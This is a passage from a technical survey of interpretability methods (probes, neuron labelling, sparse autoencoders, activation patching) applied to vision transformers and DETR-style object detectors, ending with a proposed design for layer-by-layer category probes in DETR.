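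Tokens on the object identified its class earlier and more strongly than background tokens, but in the deeper blocks both did well. Vilas and colleagues then removed one group of tokens from the input and measured the other after the last block:

| Tokens measured | With the whole image | With the other group removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

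When the model received no tokens from the object, the correct class still ranked first for nearly two-fifths of the background tokens. A probe on a detector might likewise predict "bus" from the road, so any test on DETR has to control for context.

Vilas and colleagues also found that feed-forward layers made stronger category updates than self-attention layers did, and made them mostly around the second-to-last block. The updates from self-attention layers began earlier and were spread over more tokens.

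They argue that class vectors are better than linear probes for finding what a model uses. They trained probes for each token position and layer of ViT-B/32, with ten examples per class, then removed tokens from the image in order of their probe scores. At some inner layers the probes named the class more accurately than the class vectors did, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, because the class vectors' ranking of tokens also used gradients with respect to attention, while the probes' ranking used only decoding scores.

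The method doesn't transfer directly to DETR's encoder. In a ViT, image tokens and the class token pass through the same layers. In DETR, a token's content reaches a query only through the value matrix C of cross-attention and the output matrix that follows it, here called O. A closer equivalent would be

score for category c = w꜀ · (O C y)

where y is an encoder token and w꜀ the class head's vector for c. This estimates what the token would add to the "bus" logit if a query gave it all its attention. It makes most sense for the last decoder layer, where only a feed-forward network and normalisation come between cross-attention and the class head. No one appears to have published such a reading of DETR.

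### Labelling single neurons

A neuron, in this context, is one of the numbers that a layer outputs for each token. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled neurons in four vision transformers that share an architecture of 12 blocks with 768 neurons each. They used CLIP-Dissect, a method built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It works as follows:

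1. CLIP turns each test image and each word in a list into a vector. The dot product of the two measures how well the word fits the image.
2. The method records which images activate the neuron most.
3. The neuron gets the word c that best fits those images, according to the score

log E[p(c | B)] − λ log p(c)

B is the set of strongly activating images. The first term multiplies the probabilities that the word fits each of these images, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost any image. Suppose a neuron responds most to a red bus and a red flower. If "red" fits them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, the product is 0.12. If "bus" fits them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.02, the product is 0.012, so the neuron gets the label "red".

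Dorszewski and colleagues labelled neurons using about 113,000 images and 20,000 common English words. In each layer they kept only neurons whose label scored above that layer's average, which left around 310 to 330 per layer. Colours were the most common kind of label in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones.

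The number of different labels roughly doubled from early to late layers, starting from fewer than 100. In the first layer of the model trained with image labels, 19 neurons had the label "green". The four models were trained differently, so the shared pattern doesn't depend on training with category labels. DINOv2 departed slightly from this pattern, with a steep rise in object labels in the last layer. This is somewhat relevant to detection because RF-DETR uses DINOv2 as its backbone, though training for detection may change where the object neurons are.

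Dorszewski and colleagues also labelled a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the kind of network that DETR's backbone starts from. Its layers too progressed from colours through textures to objects, which supports the expectation that DETR's image tokens already contain category information when they enter the encoder. But training on COCO then alters the backbone, and when Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned their models on birds or blood cells, the late layers generally had fewer distinct labels afterwards.

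A label describes what the images that most strongly activate a neuron have in common, which may not be what the neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to snow, and most of the snowy test images show skiers, CLIP may well label it "skiing". Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. According to a user study that Dorszewski and colleagues cite, 55 to 80 per cent of the method's labels fit, and 20 to 30 per cent of neurons have no simple description. Finding no "bus" neurons in an early layer would therefore be weak evidence that the layer lacks information about buses, since that information could be spread over many neurons.

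### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a feature dictionary, which can capture information of this distributed kind. The dictionary's directions are called features, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a version that keeps only the k largest for each activation x:

z = TopK( W₁ (x − b) )

x̂ = W₂ z + b

Training chooses W₁, W₂ and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary. Suppose b is zero, k is 2, and the toy query (2, 0, 1) gives four features the values 1.9, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.2. Only the two largest values, 1.9 and 1.1, are kept. If their directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the reconstruction is (1.9, 0, 1.1), which is close to the original query.

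If one feature of a sparse autoencoder is active on most buses and little else, "bus" corresponds to a direction in the layer the autoencoder was trained on. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns this direction without category labels, but a person still has to identify what the feature responds to. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests each such interpretation by changing the feature and observing the model's behaviour.

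The residual replacement study trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on image labels). People examined about 6,600 features, 200 per layer. In blind tests, they rated the features as more interpretable than raw neurons at every depth, and 16 participants from outside the field agreed. Interpretability was lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

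Features progressed from colours and lines to object parts and whole objects, much as the neuron labels from Dorszewski and colleagues did. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only those within a single patch. Another, in the sixth layer, responds to the foreheads of various animals. The agreement is reassuring because people named these features, whereas CLIP named the neurons.

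The study also estimates which features affect the predicted class. For a feature with value u in one layer and a feature with value d in the next, it approximates the importance of the connection as

(effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − typical u)

The two effects are gradients. The method works back from the last layer and selects the most important features in each layer. Together, these features form a circuit. Faithfulness measures how much of the class score the circuit recovers. If the full model gives a score of 10, the model with no features selected gives 2, and the circuit gives 9, faithfulness is (9 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 87.5 per cent.

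| Units in the circuit | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons chosen at random | 24.9% | 81.0% | not measured |
| Neurons chosen by the full method | 61.4% | 94.2% | not measured |
| Features chosen at random | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Features chosen by the full method | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |

These results are for the transformer trained on image labels, averaged over circuit sizes. Completeness tests how badly the model does when the circuit is removed, but even random features score 78 per cent on the version in the table, so faithfulness is more informative. Causality measures how much ablating a layer's selected features reduces the later ones, and the selected features have a smaller advantage over random ones on this measure. The evidence that these features matter to the output is therefore stronger than the evidence that the circuit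 captures the exact connections between them.

To keep circuits small, the method averages each feature over all tokens. This is reasonable for a model that outputs one label, but in a detector it would mix the activations for a bus with those for the pedestrian beside it. A version for DETR would have to separate the tokens of different objects, as well as the queries in the decoder.

### Activation patching and the counting transformer

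Activation patching tests use directly. The researcher runs a model on a source image and a target image, copies part of the source's activations into the target's run, and lets the remaining layers continue. For token i at layer l,

hᵢ(target) ← hᵢ(source)

If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied activation affects the prediction at that point. Because the replacement comes from a real image, it disturbs the model less than zeros or noise would.

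Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both patching and linear probes on a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned to count black squares and rectangles. Each image patch was either entirely black or empty. In the basic experiment, one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A, so the correct counts were 2 and 1.

| Copied activation | Source → target | Predicted count | Layers where this works |
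| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object B | two objects → one object | 1 becomes 2 | early |
| The empty place where B would be | one object → two objects | 2 becomes 1 | early |
| Object A | two objects → one object | 1 becomes 2 | middle |
| Object A | one object → two objects | 2 becomes 1 | middle |
| Class token | either direction | becomes the source's count | last |

The results for B are expected, since copying B's early activations is almost like drawing B into the picture. The results for A are more surprising, because A is in both images and copying a token that encoded only A should change nothing. By the middle layers, A's token must also contain something about the rest of the image.

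Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the total count from single tokens. Probes on object tokens were still fairly inaccurate in the middle layers, although copying those tokens could change the answer. In the last layers, their accuracy exceeded 90 per cent, but copying the tokens no longer had any effect. Probes on the class token were over 90 per cent accurate by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

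Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the class token in the middle layers. Information that arrives later could therefore correct a class token copied at that stage. Once the transfer is over, the object tokens still contain the count, but the model no longer uses it. They describe this account as preliminary.

The middle layers may also encode the count in a form that a linear probe cannot read well. In larger images, copying the shared rectangle from a source with three objects to a target with one raised the prediction from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which suggests that the count is at least imprecise in those layers.

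The study covers one trained model, 20 pairs of images and an artificial task. A count describes the whole image, whereas a category belongs to one object, so what a probe can read and what the model uses could match more closely in a detector. The results still rule out inferring that the model uses information at a layer just because a probe can read it there, or the reverse.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found a related effect in classifiers of natural images, both convolutional networks and transformers. They removed a visual cue, such as the background behind a bird, and patched the cue's original location with activations from the altered image. They measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

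withdrawability = (original score − patched score) / (original score − score without the cue)

If the class score is 6 with the cue, 2 without it and 3 after patching, withdrawability is 3/4, because patching removes 3 of the 4 points the cue added. Withdrawability stayed high in the earlier layers, even as traces of the cue began to spread to other locations. It fell sharply in later layers because the cue's influence no longer depended on its original location. If a detector behaves similarly, replacing only the tokens inside a bus's box may not remove the category "bus" from a late encoder layer.

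Unlike in the counting model, where the last object tokens became irrelevant, the last encoder layer's tokens in DETR can't all become irrelevant, because all six decoder layers read them. But a probe could still find "bus" in a token from which the queries use only evidence about windows and wheels.

### Category vectors in DETR's encoder

Earlier work of this kind on detectors, such as *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023), compared convolutional models. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, included DETR among six networks. For each image, they fitted a vector v that separates a category from its background in one layer's activations:

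predicted mask at cell j = v · hⱼ

The fit scales this mask up to the image size and adjusts v until the mask matches the annotated outline of an object, such as a bus. The usual approach fits one vector to the whole dataset, which makes it a linear probe applied to every cell. Mikriukov and colleagues instead fitted one vector per image so they could compare the vectors to see whether a category has several variants or overlaps with another. The method needs a grid of activations, so it can be applied to DETR's image tokens but not to its object queries.

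In DETR's second encoder layer, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, which Mikriukov and colleagues interpret as confusion between the categories. This overlap is the most direct published evidence on how DETR's encoder represents particular categories. It is consistent with early encoder tokens distinguishing vehicles from other objects more clearly than they distinguish one kind of vehicle from another.

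A probe might still distinguish the three vehicles despite the overlap. Each vector separates a vehicle from its own background, and these vectors can be nearly the same for different vehicles. Suppose bus tokens are (5, 1), lorry tokens (5, −1) and road tokens (0, 0). The directions from road to bus and from road to lorry are close, with a cosine similarity of 24/26, or 0.92, yet the second number separates buses from lorries perfectly. The published plot also compresses the vectors to two dimensions, which can exaggerate overlap.

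A vector fitted to one image may also rely on something specific to that image. If the bus is the only red object there, a vector for "red" will outline it well. Applying each vector to other images, with other vehicles as competing answers, would test whether the images share a "bus" direction.

### Probing object queries for depth

Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026), in *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, trained probes on the object queries of five detectors to predict each object's distance from the camera. They write that they know of no earlier work that probed the query vectors of a transformer-based detector.

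They froze each detector and kept the queries that gave an object more than 50 per cent probability. They then trained a linear probe and a small two-layer network to predict the object's distance from the vectors in the last decoder layer. The true distance came from a depth map, read at the centre of the predicted box. The street scenes came from Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic dataset, and the indoor scenes from NYUv2. They kept only cars from Virtual KITTI 2. The table gives the average error in metres.

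| Detector | Street, linear | Street, two-layer | Indoor, linear | Indoor, two-layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Conditional DETR | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Deformable DETR | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| LW-DETR | 1.26 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| RT-DETR v2 | 1.56 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

None of these detectors was trained on distances, yet the probes recovered them quite well. The two-layer probe did better than the linear one throughout, so some of the information isn't encoded linearly. Another test used real street scenes, and two-layer probes predicted each object's position in three dimensions. The average coordinate error was 0.50 metres for DETR and 0.30 metres for MonoDETR, which was trained to predict 3D positions.

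A probe may succeed partly because the query encodes the category. An object's distance is approximately

distance = focal length × real height / height in the image

With a focal length of 700 pixels and a box 100 pixels high, a person 1.7 metres tall is 11.9 metres away and a bus 3 metres tall is 21 metres away. A probe that can decode the box and the category can therefore estimate distance without other depth information.

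Kim and colleagues compared DETR's query vectors with its predicted boxes. With two-layer probes, the vectors reduced the error from 1.02 to 0.54 metres in the street scenes and from 0.77 to 0.51 metres indoors. The researchers suggest that the vectors add information about context and category. Category could explain some of the gain indoors, but differences between COCO categories cannot explain the gain in the street scenes, where every object is a car. Adding the predicted category to the box-only probe would measure its contribution indoors.

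Kim and colleagues also probed each decoder layer on the indoor images. The best layer differed between detectors, and for some an earlier layer gave slightly lower errors than the last. RT-DETR v2 did well from its first layer, which is consistent with its use of encoder tokens to initialize the queries. These results don't show at which layer a category becomes readable, because the study did not probe for categories. The study does show that queries contain more information than the class and box that the heads output, and it provides a workable method for collecting queries.

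*CSPCL* (2025), a paper on detecting prohibited items, argues from the decoder's update equations that the category information in the initial content queries gradually gives way to information about contours, edges and shapes. Category probes could test this claim. The paper's example is the DINO detector, whose initial content queries are the same for every image and so can't identify the category of any particular object. The updated queries may well encode both shape and category.

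As of October 2026, there appears to be no published layer-by-layer category probe of a DETR-type detector with controls like those above. There also seem to be no published studies of category-selective neurons, sparse autoencoders or activation patching in such detectors, including open-vocabulary ones. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes this kind of research as still emerging even for vision transformers, and it reviews work on those and on vision-language models.

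### How to build a category probe for DETR

COCO's 5,000 validation images would be a suitable source, because DETR did not train on them. At about seven objects per image they contain some 35,000 objects. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Divide the images into a training and a test set for the probe, keeping everything from one image together.
2. Assign an image token to an object if the centre of its cell lies inside the object's box. Leave out tokens that lie in several boxes. COCO's outlines can then remove cells that show only background.
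3. Match each object to the final query whose box overlaps it most, and follow that query back through the decoder layers. Do not use class scores for the match, since this would favour objects that DETR classified correctly.
4. Train separate probes on the backbone's output, on the 256-number tokens after projection, after each encoder layer, and on the matched queries after each decoder layer. Use the same objects throughout.
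5. Average the accuracy over categories, so that people do not dominate the result.

Suppressed duplicates should form a separate group, to test whether the decoder lowers their class scores without erasing the category.

The choice of tokens may affect a probe's results considerably. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored tokens by their dot product with a category's vector in models other than detectors. On one image dataset, the share of a category's own tokens that scored above 98 per cent of unrelated tokens rose with depth but levelled off at about 40 per cent. Using only the highest-scoring tokens to recognise which categories a COCO image contains gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for an average over tokens. A probe that treats all of an object's tokens alike could therefore miss a category that a few of them encode clearly.

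The encoder can also make single tokens more informative without adding information about the object. Suppose each of 16 tokens on a bus carries a signal of 1 in favour of "bus" over "lorry", with independent noise of standard deviation 2. A probe would be right 69 per cent of the time using a single token and 98 per cent using the average of all 16. If self-attention averages the tokens, single-token accuracy rises to 98 per cent, although the backbone's output already contained all the information needed. Probing both single tokens and the object's average at each layer would reveal this.

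Several further probes would measure how much of the accuracy comes from elsewhere:

| Input to the probe | What it can show |
| --- | --- |
| The annotated box alone | how well size and position predict the category |
| Tokens around the object but outside its box | how much category information the surroundings contain |
| Tokens from a DETR with a trained backbone and a random encoder | what untrained mixing does to the backbone's information |
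| Real tokens with control labels | whether the probe memorises objects |

Probe results on the surrounding tokens need careful interpretation, because self-attention can copy information about a bus into the tokens for the road around it. Goldberg and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by taking their negative examples only from images without the category. For DETR, one could also paint the bus out of the photograph and probe the same cells again. If the probe still detected "bus", it would be using the scene or traces of the editing. Reporting results separately for small, medium and large objects would guard against another source of error, since a small object may share its only token with its neighbours.

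Patching could then test whether DETR uses the category information that probes can decode. The experimenter would paste a bus and a lorry of similar size into the same place in the same scene, copy the lorry's tokens into the bus image at one encoder layer, and record how much the difference between the "bus" and "lorry" logits changes. Repeating this with a wider ring of tokens would measure how far the evidence has spread across the image.

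The same swap can be made with the matched query after each decoder layer. If a query copied from the lorry image into the bus image after layer 2 still ends as "bus", the later layers must have replaced its category using evidence from the image or from other queries. A probe might still decode "lorry" from that query at layer 2, just as a probe could decode the count from the counting model's class token several layers before that token determined the answer.
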